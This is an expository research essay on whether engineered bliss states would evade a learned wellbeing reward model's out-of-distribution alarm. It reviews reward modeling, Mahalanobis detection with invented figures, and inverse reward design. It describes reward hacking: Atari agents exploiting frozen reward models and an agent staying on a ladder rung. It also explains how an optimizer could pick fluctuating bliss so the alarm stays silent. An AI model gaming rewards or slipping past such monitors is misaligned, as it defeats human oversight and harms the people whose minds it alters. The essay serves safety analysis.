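# Why engineered bliss states might look in-distribution to a learned wellbeing reward model

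## Learned wellbeing rewards and caution about the unfamiliar

A wellbeing reward model is a learned function that scores how well people are doing. Developers train it on examples that humans have labelled or compared, and an AI system can then choose actions that lead to higher scores. The model is reliable only on cases like its training examples, so researchers have proposed that the AI hold back or ask a human when it meets an unfamiliar case.

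That safeguard may not catch engineered bliss. If an AI put people into a permanent state of intense good feeling, the reward model might detect only high reported satisfaction, a cheerful mood and no complaints, all of which are ordinary. The safeguard would then never activate.

### How a reward model learns from people

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes training a reward model to predict a user's feedback on outcomes. A separate system, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high predicted reward. The user has to be able to judge the result but doesn't need to know how to do the task.

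The feedback often takes the form of comparisons. An annotator looks at two items, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual statistical tool for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a pair of scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 points to every score would not change the probabilities. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". It adds that the source of the labels determines which distinctions the model can learn. If no annotator ever compared happiness that came from a person's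 life with happiness that came from a device, training provides no signal for scoring the two differently.

A feature is a quantity that the reward model computes from a situation and uses for scoring. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design for text. A language model converts the text into a long list of numbers, which are the features, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Two situations that produce the same numbers get the same score, however much they differ in other ways. Real features are rarely as simple as a label like "reported satisfaction" suggests, and Leike and colleagues warn that a reward model's internal representations may not match any short phrase in ordinary language.

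The features in one real wellbeing score do have names. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked nine people which of two short videos was more pleasant, and kept the pairs on which at least eight agreed. Other annotators had already recorded which of 27 emotions each video evoked. When the researchers used only joy to predict the comparisons, they were right 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. Using all 27 emotions raised this to 89.6%. Part of that gap probably arose because the team deliberately paired some videos that evoked similar emotions. Still, the result shows how much a score can depend on which features go into it.

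The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples come. Mazeika and colleagues used silent video clips that averaged about 14 seconds. They removed the sound because they wanted to study how feelings depend on what happens in a video, and were less interested in feelings induced by a soundtrack. That was sensible for their question, but it also removed from the data an everyday case in which somebody engineers a mood directly.

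A broader model of wellbeing would need examples that follow people through their lives, and several groups have suggested or used suitable signals. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer a mode optimized for users' long-term wellbeing. They propose asking users questions days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and measuring regret and progress toward goals. They would also have the system monitor users for rising distress and disruption to sleep or work.

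Signals that are easier to collect are already in use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction, and cautions that this model on its own would over-weight positive tone. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) rewards a chatbot according to the final mood of a simulated user, scored from 0 to 100. No human labelled those moods, so the score is not strictly a wellbeing reward model, but it does make good mood the target.

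People get used to pleasant changes, so a boost that looks good today may be gone in a month. The delayed questions that Anderson and colleagues favour can detect this, but they would not detect a good feeling engineered to last. A person in permanent bliss would answer the second questionnaire as happily as the first and report no regret. A measure of progress toward goals is more likely to detect such a state, provided the person has stopped pursuing goals.

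### What engineered bliss is, and why people disagree about it

An engineered bliss state is a lasting condition of intense good feeling produced by acting directly on the systems that generate mood, without changing the person's circumstances. The means might be a drug, an electrode or a technology that does not exist yet. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, treats this as a form of wireheading, the direct stimulation of an agent's reward mechanism so that it registers success without achieving its goals. The term comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, and some kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. In the AI version, drugging everyone turns out to be the most effective way for a powerful system to reach a simple goal such as making humans happy.

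In an engineered bliss state, the person's survey answers are honest. An investigator who interviewed them, watched their face and talked to their family would correctly conclude that they feel wonderful. An AI that faked happiness by altering survey answers, or by frightening people into giving cheerful ones, would instead be tampering with sensors, which means making measurements look good while the thing measured is not good.

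Many people would still object to imposing such a state, because people should choose for themselves how to live. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, warn on similar grounds against AI that treats wellbeing as a single objective to maximize. Many people would also object that the feeling no longer depends on what happens in the person's life, so it would continue unchanged if a friend died or everything the person had worked for failed.

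Hedonists reject the second objection because they hold that pleasure and pain are all that ultimately matters to how well a life goes. Defenders of this view include the philosophers Henry Sidgwick, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Mazeika and colleagues cite when they treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing. On this view, a person in lasting bliss is doing extremely well, the reward model's high score is correct, and an AI that held back would be withholding an enormous good. A hedonist can still have practical worries, such as the one raised by the starving rats. Bliss that stops people from feeding themselves or looking after their children may produce less pleasure overall.

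Whether the safeguard activates is a factual question about the AI system and does not depend on whether hedonism is true. The dispute over hedonism does affect how to judge a safeguard that stays inactive. Most people would consider this a dangerous failure. A hedonist could consider it harmless, but even a convinced hedonist has reason to want the AI to consult a human before permanently changing someone's brain, because the reward model or hedonism itself could be wrong.

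### Why designers want caution outside the training distribution

A machine learning model usually gives meaningful predictions only for inputs from its training distribution. Leike and colleagues consider this problem worse for the reward model than for the agent, because developers can sometimes retrain the agent if the reward model is still intact. The agent also makes the problem worse, because its search for high scores can lead it away from the cases that people labelled.

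In an experiment with Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward the model gave the agent rose, while the agent's actual game score collapsed. One possible cause is that common neural networks extrapolate linearly far beyond their training data, so an extreme enough input can receive an arbitrarily large reward.

The same difficulty arises in training chatbots. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this happens because the reward model learns from the output of an early version of the chatbot and then has to score later versions, whose output drifts increasingly far from what it learned on.

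In 2018 Leike and colleagues saw no principled solution. As a stopgap, they suggested detecting inputs from outside the training distribution and deferring to a human operator. They also suggested that an agent could make risk-averse choices when its reward model was very uncertain. One common way to estimate that uncertainty is to train several reward models on similar data, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the uncertainty estimates of the time were not good enough to handle unfamiliar states reliably.

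Two years later Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analysed a stricter version, in which developers train the agent to halt when it encounters a state sufficiently far outside the distribution. He pointed out that the reward model then has to be right only in situations the agent classifies as familiar. That standard is much easier to meet, but it depends heavily on the agent's classification being correct. If the agent wrongly classifies a situation as familiar, everyone will be relying on the reward model there, even if no human has ever judged a case like it.

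### Why the alarm might stay silent

The claim is that engineered bliss could be a situation of this kind. If the reward model works from a short record for each person, one record might describe somebody in the middle of a very good week: satisfaction nine out of ten, cheerful in conversation, no complaints. The record of somebody with an implant that holds their mood at its peak for life could contain the same entries. A detector that compares records with the training examples would find plenty of matches for both. Both people are therefore in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the training examples closely enough, in the features used, that the detector doesn't flag them.

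Leike and colleagues worried that detectors were too crude to recognize a strange input. Here, even a perfect detector could miss the problem, because the strange part never reaches it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises engineers to watch for disagreement among verifiers and for unusually high reward with weak independent validation. Those are good signs of a faked result, but they would also miss a case of real bliss, because independent checks on the person's mood would confirm the score.

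However, a detector could flag the record as unusual if it mentioned the implant or contained ten years of daily mood readings without a bad day. Whether engineered bliss looks in-distribution therefore depends largely on what the features include, and on whether a permanent state still breaks down into pieces that are each familiar.

The effect of caution also depends on what triggers it. State-keyed caution makes an AI hold back or ask when the resulting situation looks unlike its training examples. Route-keyed caution makes it do so when high reward comes through a causal path absent from those examples.

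A bank account shows the difference between a state-keyed check and a route-keyed one. Suppose a customer who normally has £2,000 suddenly has £30,000. A state-keyed check is based on the balance, which passes because thousands of customers have about £30,000. A route-keyed check is based on how the money arrived. Nearly all the money in the bank's records came from wages and ordinary transfers, but this came from a company that nobody at the bank has heard of, so the bank holds the payment and phones the customer. The money is real whichever check the bank uses, just as the happiness in engineered bliss is real. The call may turn out to be unnecessary, because an inheritance would trigger the same check.

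The training data has many examples of happy people, but it may have none of happiness produced by an implanted electrode. Researchers have worked on ways to make a system respond to how a state was produced, including mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model's output arises for the same reasons as its outputs on trusted examples.

### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody appears to have tested the claim directly. A direct test would give records of people in engineered bliss to a wellbeing reward model with a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and check whether the detector flags them. Since no such people exist, the experimenters would have to write the records themselves, and their choice of what to include would largely determine the result.

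The available evidence is indirect. Theory can establish the conditions under which a new combination of familiar features goes unnoticed. Experiments on simpler systems measure how often detectors miss unfamiliar states in practice, though those states are not bliss. Doctors' descriptions of patients whose mood rose because of brain stimulation or illness give some idea of what a record of induced happiness would contain. Deployed AI systems that companies optimized for users' approval show what happens when a good reaction becomes the target. Survey answers about whether the source of happiness matters to people bear on whether human labels would train a reward model to take that source into account.

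## How permanent bliss breaks down into familiar features

The argument that engineered bliss would pass as familiar has five premises:

1. The reward model's score and the alarm for unfamiliar cases both depend on a situation only through a set of features.
2. A person in engineered bliss has feature values that fit the pattern of the training examples.
3. An alarm computed from those features stays silent for values that fit the pattern.
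4. The reward model gives such values a high score, because annotators preferred people who had them.
5. The AI picks whatever leads to the highest score and holds back only when the alarm goes off.

It follows that if the AI can produce engineered bliss and has no higher-scoring option, it will produce it without asking anyone.

The premise that the alarm doesn't go off for familiar values is the hardest of these to dispute, because an alarm that went off for ordinary happy people would be useless. The premise about the AI's choices just describes state-keyed caution. Critics could more easily dispute the premises that the features leave out what is odd about bliss and that annotators' choices would teach a model to reward the feeling itself.

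### Why identical features defeat every detector

Write φ(s) for the list of feature values that a model computes from a situation s. The reward is some function g of that list. Let b be a case of engineered bliss and t a training example of a happy person. If φ(b) = φ(t), then

r(b) = g(φ(b)) = g(φ(t)) = r(t)

and both get the same score. The same reasoning holds whatever g computes. It could be the distance from the average training example, an estimate of how common such features are, or the disagreement within an ensemble whose members all use φ. A designer who makes the alarm more sensitive until it flags the bliss will also flag the happy person in the training data.

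Two situations will rarely have identical feature lists, but nearly identical lists are almost as bad. If a detector's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two feature lists, its outputs for b and t differ by at most L times the distance between φ(b) and φ(t).

An ensemble can avoid this result if its members compute different features, because b would then have to match a familiar example in every member's features. That could still happen if the members all learned from records with the same gaps. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) notes that using an ensemble does not rule out all its members making the same mistake.

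Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem with image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on its features could pick out dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its features. Given a random dog image and a random image from the familiar classes, the detector ranked the dog as more unfamiliar only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

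The team also estimated how well any detector could do with a given set of features. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector doesn't have. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of images. A more flexible classifier might reduce that error.

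Features can match because the model discarded a relevant fact, and there is good evidence that networks discard a lot. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could change what almost any image depicted without changing the network's hidden activations. Feather and colleagues later built artificial images and sounds to match a model's internal activations for a real example. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the images that matched a network's deeper layers looked like noise to people, who could name them barely better than chance. These inputs were deliberately constructed, so they show that very different things can share features, but not how often this happens by accident.

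Researchers call the accidental version feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as a network placing unfamiliar inputs in regions of feature space that belong to familiar ones. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) defines it as a network giving a new realization of a feature the same representation as familiar ones. This definition suits bliss particularly well because an implant would be a new realization of happiness.

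One remedy is to require that distances between features roughly preserve distances between inputs:

K₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ d(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ K₂ · d(x, x′)

The left-hand inequality prevents a network from mapping two clearly different inputs to the same point. But designers have a reason to let a network discard some information. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), forcing a network to retain colour while it learned to recognise ordinary digits made it worse at recognising coloured ones.

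Features can also match because the record never included the relevant fact. The remedy doesn't help here, because identical records are at distance zero, so the inequality allows them to have identical features.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the reward model and the alarm both use three features from one week of a person's life. All the figures in this example are invented.

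| Feature | Average in training data | Standard deviation | Person in bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Positive affect, or cheerfulness (0–10) | 6 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Complaints per week | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely values spread around the average. Satisfied people tend to be cheerful (correlation 0.6), and both satisfied and cheerful people tend to complain less (correlation −0.4 in each case).

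A common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record lies from the average while allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlations between them. If x is the record, μ the training average and Σ the table of variances and covariances, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The calculation can be done one feature at a time. A satisfaction of 9.5 is 1.67 SDs above average, and squaring that gives 2.78. Given the correlation, people that satisfied should average about 8 on positive affect, with an SD of 1.6. The person in bliss is 1.5 points higher, which adds (1.5/1.6)², or 0.88. Someone so satisfied and cheerful would typically make about 0.3 complaints a week, so making none adds only 0.03. The total is about 3.7.

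If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of ordinary records have a squared distance below 7.8. An alarm set at that limit would not flag the person in bliss. About 30% of ordinary people would have a larger squared distance than this person, because good signs tend to occur together. Even a perfect week, with two tens and no complaints, has a squared distance of only 5.0.

Scores on ten-point scales and counts of complaints don't really follow a normal distribution, so a real designer would set the limit from data. That data would still include very happy weeks.

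A scale without a ceiling could make bliss detectable. If the instrument allowed a positive affect score of 14, four SDs above average, the squared distance would be about 17, enough to trigger the alarm. An intensity that no human has experienced is therefore easier to detect than an excellent mood, provided the instrument can register the difference. Even then, a few extreme cases in the training data can make detection harder. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that such cases can lie closer to some unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

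### How permanence disappears from the record

The three features describe a single week, so they would be the same whether the person's mood returned to normal the following Monday or stayed at its peak for the next ten years.

The reward can also fail to account for permanence. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) explains that the usual method for learning from behaviour over time gives each moment a reward and adds them up. Ten years of bliss would then get about 520 times the reward of one blissful week. This sum cannot represent the view that a feeling is good for a week but bad if it never stops, unless the description of each moment includes some history.

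Designers could include that history. Suppose a fourth feature measures how much a person's mood varies over a year, with an average of 1.2 and an SD of 0.4, and is uncorrelated with the other three. Bliss that hardly varies might score 0.1, which is 2.75 SDs below average. That adds 7.6 to the squared distance, bringing it to about 11.2. This exceeds the 95% limit of 9.5 for four features, so the alarm goes off.

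The result depends on how strict the limit is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to a chatbot's reward model, with an example limit that only 1% of reference replies would exceed by chance. For four features that limit is 13.3, and the unvarying bliss would pass.

Permanent bliss would also pass at the 95% limit if the mood went up and down a little. With a variation of 0.9, the squared distance is only about 4.2. In this example, any variation between about 0.24 and the average would avoid setting off the alarm. An AI that compares many possible interventions and discards those that set off the alarm would reject the steady version and keep a fluctuating one, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. The people affected would have slightly better and worse days, but would feel wonderful on all of them.

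A more useful feature would measure whether mood responds to events. People's moods tend to fall after a bereavement and rise after good news. If an implant produced ups and downs on a schedule, the person's mood would vary by a normal amount but have little connection with what was happening to them. A detector with records of both moods and events could pick this up. The AI could respond by making the implant react to events too, although the resulting state would be less blissful.

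### Ordinary values in a new combination

An alarm that checked each feature separately would miss many odd cases. For example, someone might have a satisfaction of 9.5, no complaints and a positive affect of 2.5. Each value is as far from its average as in the original bliss example, but people this satisfied rarely have such low positive affect. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 15.9, about twice the limit of 7.8. This distance can therefore detect a new combination of ordinary values, if the conflicting features are in the record.

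Duan, He and colleagues (2025) formalize such cases in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*. They describe a situation as a list of basic elements, z = (z₁, …, zₙ), and study cases where every element appears somewhere in training but the particular list has zero probability there. For example, a self-driving car might have learned to avoid trees and to wait for pedestrians without ever having to do both at once.

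In one experiment, an AI learned from recorded driving and was then tested on a simulated roundabout with new combinations of traffic. It predicted similar values for the new situations and familiar ones, even though the predictions were unreliable. A designer who looked only at the predicted values could not have told that the situations were new. The experiment supports only part of the argument about bliss, because it used a driving system that predicted future reward and did not test a separate alarm.

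*Reward splintering for AI design* similarly treats "happiness" as a label for a collection of correlated features. The label works well until those features stop being correlated, which can happen in unfamiliar circumstances and which the post calls model splintering. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue that a safe AI must be able to extend concepts beyond the context in which it learned them.

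Engineered bliss is difficult for this approach because satisfaction, cheerfulness and the absence of complaints occur together even more consistently than usual. But these signs may no longer accompany the rest of a good life, such as friendships, projects and an accurate view of the world. Monitoring only the signs would give an AI no evidence that the concept has splintered.

The argument can fail if we add a feature for what is missing from the blissful person's life. Suppose the fourth feature is now the number of hours a person spends each week on projects and with other people. Its average is 20, its SD is 8, and its correlation is 0.5 with both satisfaction and positive affect and −0.3 with complaints. If the person in bliss spends 8 hours, that is not remarkable in itself, since about one person in fifteen spends less, but it is very unusual for someone so happy. The squared distance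 rises to about 13.4, which sets off the alarm. It would have been only 5.9 if the hours were uncorrelated with the other features.

The same feature can change the reward. If annotators preferred happy people with friends to equally happy people without them, the model would probably learn to score isolated bliss below an equally happy ordinary life. The AI would then have a reason to preserve friendships even without an alarm.

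Some goods are easier to measure than others. A diary might record hours spent with friends, but measuring contact with reality would require comparing a person's beliefs with what is true. People in a convincing simulation could report a full social life. Bliss could also leave someone sociable and hard-working, so their hours with friends would look normal. Many objections to bliss would then be weaker, though people might still object that nobody asked for that person's consent.

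### Why labels may reward the signs of a good life

The premise that a reward model would score bliss highly needs its own support, because annotators might care about much more than mood. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain how a model can still learn to reward things that people value only for what they lead to.

Suppose an annotator watches two short clips of somebody's life. One ends with the person cheerful and energetic, and the other with them listless. The annotator may choose the first partly because they expect the person to go on to see friends and finish what they started, as cheerful people usually do, even though the clip doesn't show any of that.

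Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward r of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its value V, which also includes the rewards likely to follow. They assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. Standard reward learning assumes that people add up only the rewards in the clip, so the learned reward has to account for the annotator's expectations as well. The researchers call this conflation and define it as

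c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

where r̂ is the learned reward, c and k only change its scale and starting point, and β between 0 and 1 measures how much value has leaked into the reward. They prove that if annotators compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant. In that case β is 1.

Such a mistake can be disastrous, even though the AI would still earn points for progress. The researchers use a model with three states to show why. A common state has a reward of 0, a means to the goal has a reward of −1, and the goal has a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the AI returns to the common state and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave again. It can stay at the means indefinitely.

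Take M = 100 and a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means 5 instead of −1. A circuit then appears to earn about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 5. The AI therefore stays at the means forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for a large enough goal reward and a long enough wait, even slight conflation produces this outcome.

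Something similar happened in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. People had preferred clips that showed progress, so the learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so and gradually lengthen the time. An AI that learned to reward those short successes might keep producing them without curing the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming.

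People may value cheerfulness mainly because of what usually comes with it. The satisfactions that many people care about most, such as raising a child or finishing a long project, take years and cannot be repeated at will, but an implant could supply a good mood every day without them. A reward model that had learned to score cheerfulness according to annotators' expectations would then rate permanent bliss highest, even though the implant had separated the mood from the things annotators expected to come with it.

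The comparison has limits. Marklund and colleagues prove their results about disastrous outcomes only for the three-state model, and they consider their definition of conflation too strict for most real settings. Their argument also requires the means to be much worse in itself than an average state. Most people think pleasure has some value, so they might regard lasting bliss as disappointing rather than as the worst possible outcome, and hedonists would reject the comparison altogether.

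Annotators can also judge by facts the AI system can't access. Van Roy points out that people may have in mind a different description of the situation from the one the AI uses. An annotator who watches a cheerful person assumes the cheerfulness has an ordinary cause. If the record omits that cause, the model learns to reward cheerfulness in general.

### Whether a capable model would find bliss strange

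A natural objection is that only a crude system would make this mistake. Current language models can easily explain that a lifelong happiness implant is unusual, and many people would expect a more advanced AI to understand this even better.

The dispute goes back at least to 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that designers then use what the machines learned as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the plan in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. He asked elsewhere whether such a system might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human, and fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning in general with one particular algorithm.

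A modern system could certainly distinguish a drawing from a person. Engineered bliss is a harder case because the person and the happiness are both real. The system would have to have information about the implant or that the mood is permanent, and that information would have to affect its behaviour.

Representing an oddity is different from using it. Since the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, the difference between the scores of two situations A and B is

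r(A) − r(B) = w₁(φ₁(A) − φ₁(B)) + w₂(φ₂(A) − φ₂(B)) + …

Suppose one feature records whether an implant controls the person's mood. If nobody in the training data has an implant, this feature is zero in every example and doesn't affect any comparison. If its weight starts at zero, the weight stays at zero, so the implant won't affect the score even if the model represents it perfectly.

Real features are less tidy, so the objection has some force. A description of an implant might activate features that also respond to sedation or addiction, which annotators may have scored low. A model pretrained on large amounts of text could therefore give bliss a low score even though no annotator had considered it. It could also give bliss a high score if the description resembled a successful treatment for depression. The result would depend on the model and the description, and would have to be tested.

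The alarm is more likely than the reward to respond to the oddity. Mahalanobis distance ignores the reward's weights and counts a change as larger when the feature varied little in training. With four features, an implant reading that was five standard deviations from average and independent of the other features would add 25 to the squared distance and set off the alarm immediately.

Large models have far more features, however. With 1,000 independent features, an ordinary record has a squared distance of about 1,000, and the 95% limit is about 1,075. The same implant reading would bring a typical record to 1,025, which is still under the limit. A reading ten SDs from average would add 100 and usually be caught. Li and colleagues found that irrelevant features make detection worse in practice. When they kept only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images,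 Mahalanobis detection improved by an average of more than 10 percentage points. But the best features for one set often made detection worse for another, and choosing the right ones requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar cases will look like.

Miao and colleagues reduce the clutter in a reward model's features by training it to preserve information about which reply people prefer and penalizing other information about the text. They then look for replies whose features are an unusually large Mahalanobis distance from those of replies the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. They tested four language models on 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify replies that exploited flaws in the reward, such as repetitive or excessively cautious ones. Those replies clearly stood out in the filtered features, whereas outliers in an ordinary reward model's features were more scattered and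 didn't reliably indicate a problem.

That is encouraging for faults that annotators have learned to dislike. For bliss, the filter could remove the information needed to trigger the alarm. If the presence of an implant never helped to predict a preference, the training penalty favors discarding that information. An unfiltered model might retain it, but among thousands of other details that make it hard to detect.

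Designers could instead write descriptions of engineered bliss and train a detector to recognize them. Li and colleagues tested this general method by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly labeled bottles and cans "something else", but it failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. A detector trained on stories about electrodes might similarly miss a drug or a gene therapy that made people happy for life.

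They could also ask a language model whether a proposed outcome is strange, and require the AI to stop if the answer is yes. This would use the understanding that the objection relies on, and it could work well if the description mentioned how the happiness came about. The identical-features result assumes that everything depends on the same φ, so it would not apply to this separate safeguard, which would have access to more information.

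## Experiments on caution triggered by unfamiliar states

Researchers have tested several kinds of caution triggered by unfamiliar states, using simulated maps, video games, photographs and chatbot replies. None of these experiments involved human wellbeing, but they show what a system has to observe before it becomes cautious. The argument about bliss depends largely on that.

### Treating a written reward as a clue

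*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages walking on grass. She doesn't think about lava. On every map she has in mind, a reward that ignores lava and one that severely punishes it would produce the same behaviour, so the robot has no grounds for assuming that she meant it to ignore lava.

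The method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The reward for a path ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) is the path's list of features and w is a list of weights. If w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and w* for the weights that would capture what she really wants, the researchers assume that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)])

The expectation E is an average over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take on the training map. Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would actually like on the maps she considered. The number β measures how good she is at choosing such a reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*, given the reward she wrote.

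If the training map has no lava, the lava feature is zero on every path, so the expectation is the same whatever weight w* gives to lava. Alice's reward then provides no information about that weight, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

As described earlier, ordinary reward learning can give the feature for a bliss implant a weight of zero. Inverse reward design would instead leave the weight unknown, so the implant could turn out to be very good or very bad.

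The robot then needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a set of plausible weights w₁, w₂, … and choose the path whose worst score is highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of ( min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) )

In an invented example, reaching the target is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.05. One route takes four steps and crosses a single square of lava, and another takes ten steps on dirt. If the robot draws three sets of weights, which value the lava at −10, 0 and +10, the short route scores −9.2, 0.8 or 10.8, and the long route always scores 0.5. The robot compares the worst scores, so it takes the long route. A robot that compared average scores would cross the lava, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. Uncertainty about the reward therefore makes a robot cautious only if its planning rule penalizes that uncertainty.

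The researchers also tried taking the minimum separately at each step of the path. This worked more reliably because it requires only one pessimistic sample for each type of terrain, rather than a single sample that is pessimistic about every type.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change which path scores best in the worst case. Setting the average features of the training map to zero worked best in a preliminary comparison. With that setting, a robot falls back on behaving much like it would have in training. A wellbeing AI with an equivalent setting would leave people with roughly the kind of lives that annotators had seen.

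### What happened in Lavaland

The team tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava at least once.

In the easiest condition, the robot had a feature that directly indicated lava, and it avoided lava more often than a robot that took Alice's reward literally. This gives hope that an AI could be made cautious about implants, provided that it has a feature for them.

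A harder condition removed the lava feature and instead described each square with 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice gave target squares a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. To turn these values into a reward function, she could either fit a linear formula to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, or train a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attach the reward to the label.

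The cautious robot's performance relative to the literal one was about the same with the raw numbers as with an explicit lava feature. Lava produced unusual combinations of numbers, and many formulas that fitted dirt, grass and target equally well scored those combinations very differently. Some of the scores were very low, so worst-case planning steered the robot away from lava.

Every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had to call each lava square dirt, grass or target. On a map with several lava squares, there was a fair chance it would call at least one a target. The cautious robot also had a harder inference problem, because the labels were no longer a linear function of the numbers it observed.

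A wellbeing questionnaire resembles the classifier because it has a scale from dissatisfied to satisfied but no separate answer for "satisfied because of an implant". Someone in engineered bliss would therefore give the same answer as someone with an excellent life, which is like labeling the lava in Lavaland as "target".

The wellbeing case could be worse than the experiment suggests. Alice's reward used the labels, but the robot could still reason about the 50 raw numbers. An AI that receives only questionnaire scores has no other data to use. If bliss and a happy life have identical features, no detector can separate them. Worst-case planning can't either, because w·φ gives them the same score for every possible w, including the most pessimistic one.

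### When two familiar signals disagree

Another Lavaland condition suggests that an AI can be cautious even when the features it detects are familiar. The robot had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors' readings always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target.

A robot that followed Alice's reward literally could head for these squares if her reward relied on the sensor that registered a target. The cautious robot gave equal probability to a reward that used the other sensor, because both rewards would have produced the same behaviour in training. With a target worth 1 and grass worth −0.2, a strange square scores 1 under one reward and −0.2 under the other. A real target scores 1 under both, so the cautious robot went there.

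The sensor readings for grass and target were both familiar, and the robot became cautious only because they occurred together. So this kind of caution can detect a new combination of ordinary features, much as the Mahalanobis distance did for someone who was very satisfied but not cheerful.

Engineered bliss passes this test if all the signals are mood signals. Satisfaction, cheerfulness and a lack of complaints would all indicate a very happy person, like two sensors that both register a target. To become cautious, the robot would need a signal that normally accompanies happiness but is missing here, such as time with friends or moods that respond to events. It would also help if the two had almost always occurred together in training. If happy people in the data were often lonely, the designer's reward would already reflect how much loneliness matters, leaving less uncertainty.

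Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method. A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar good thing, "like a giant pot of gold". They expect that the robot will need to ask its designer questions to overcome this. A hedonist could say that bliss is also an unfamiliar good thing, and would have the same reason to want the AI to ask.

### Two goals that fit the same training data

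The two-sensor robot considered more than one reward that fitted its training. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the concept extrapolation paper mentioned earlier, has made this the centre of his approach to AI safety. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a simple version of wireheading. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people, with "happy" written on each picture, and pictures of unsmiling people, with "sad" written on each. If it later gains the ability to change the text, it can earn its reward by writing "happy" across a picture of someone miserable.

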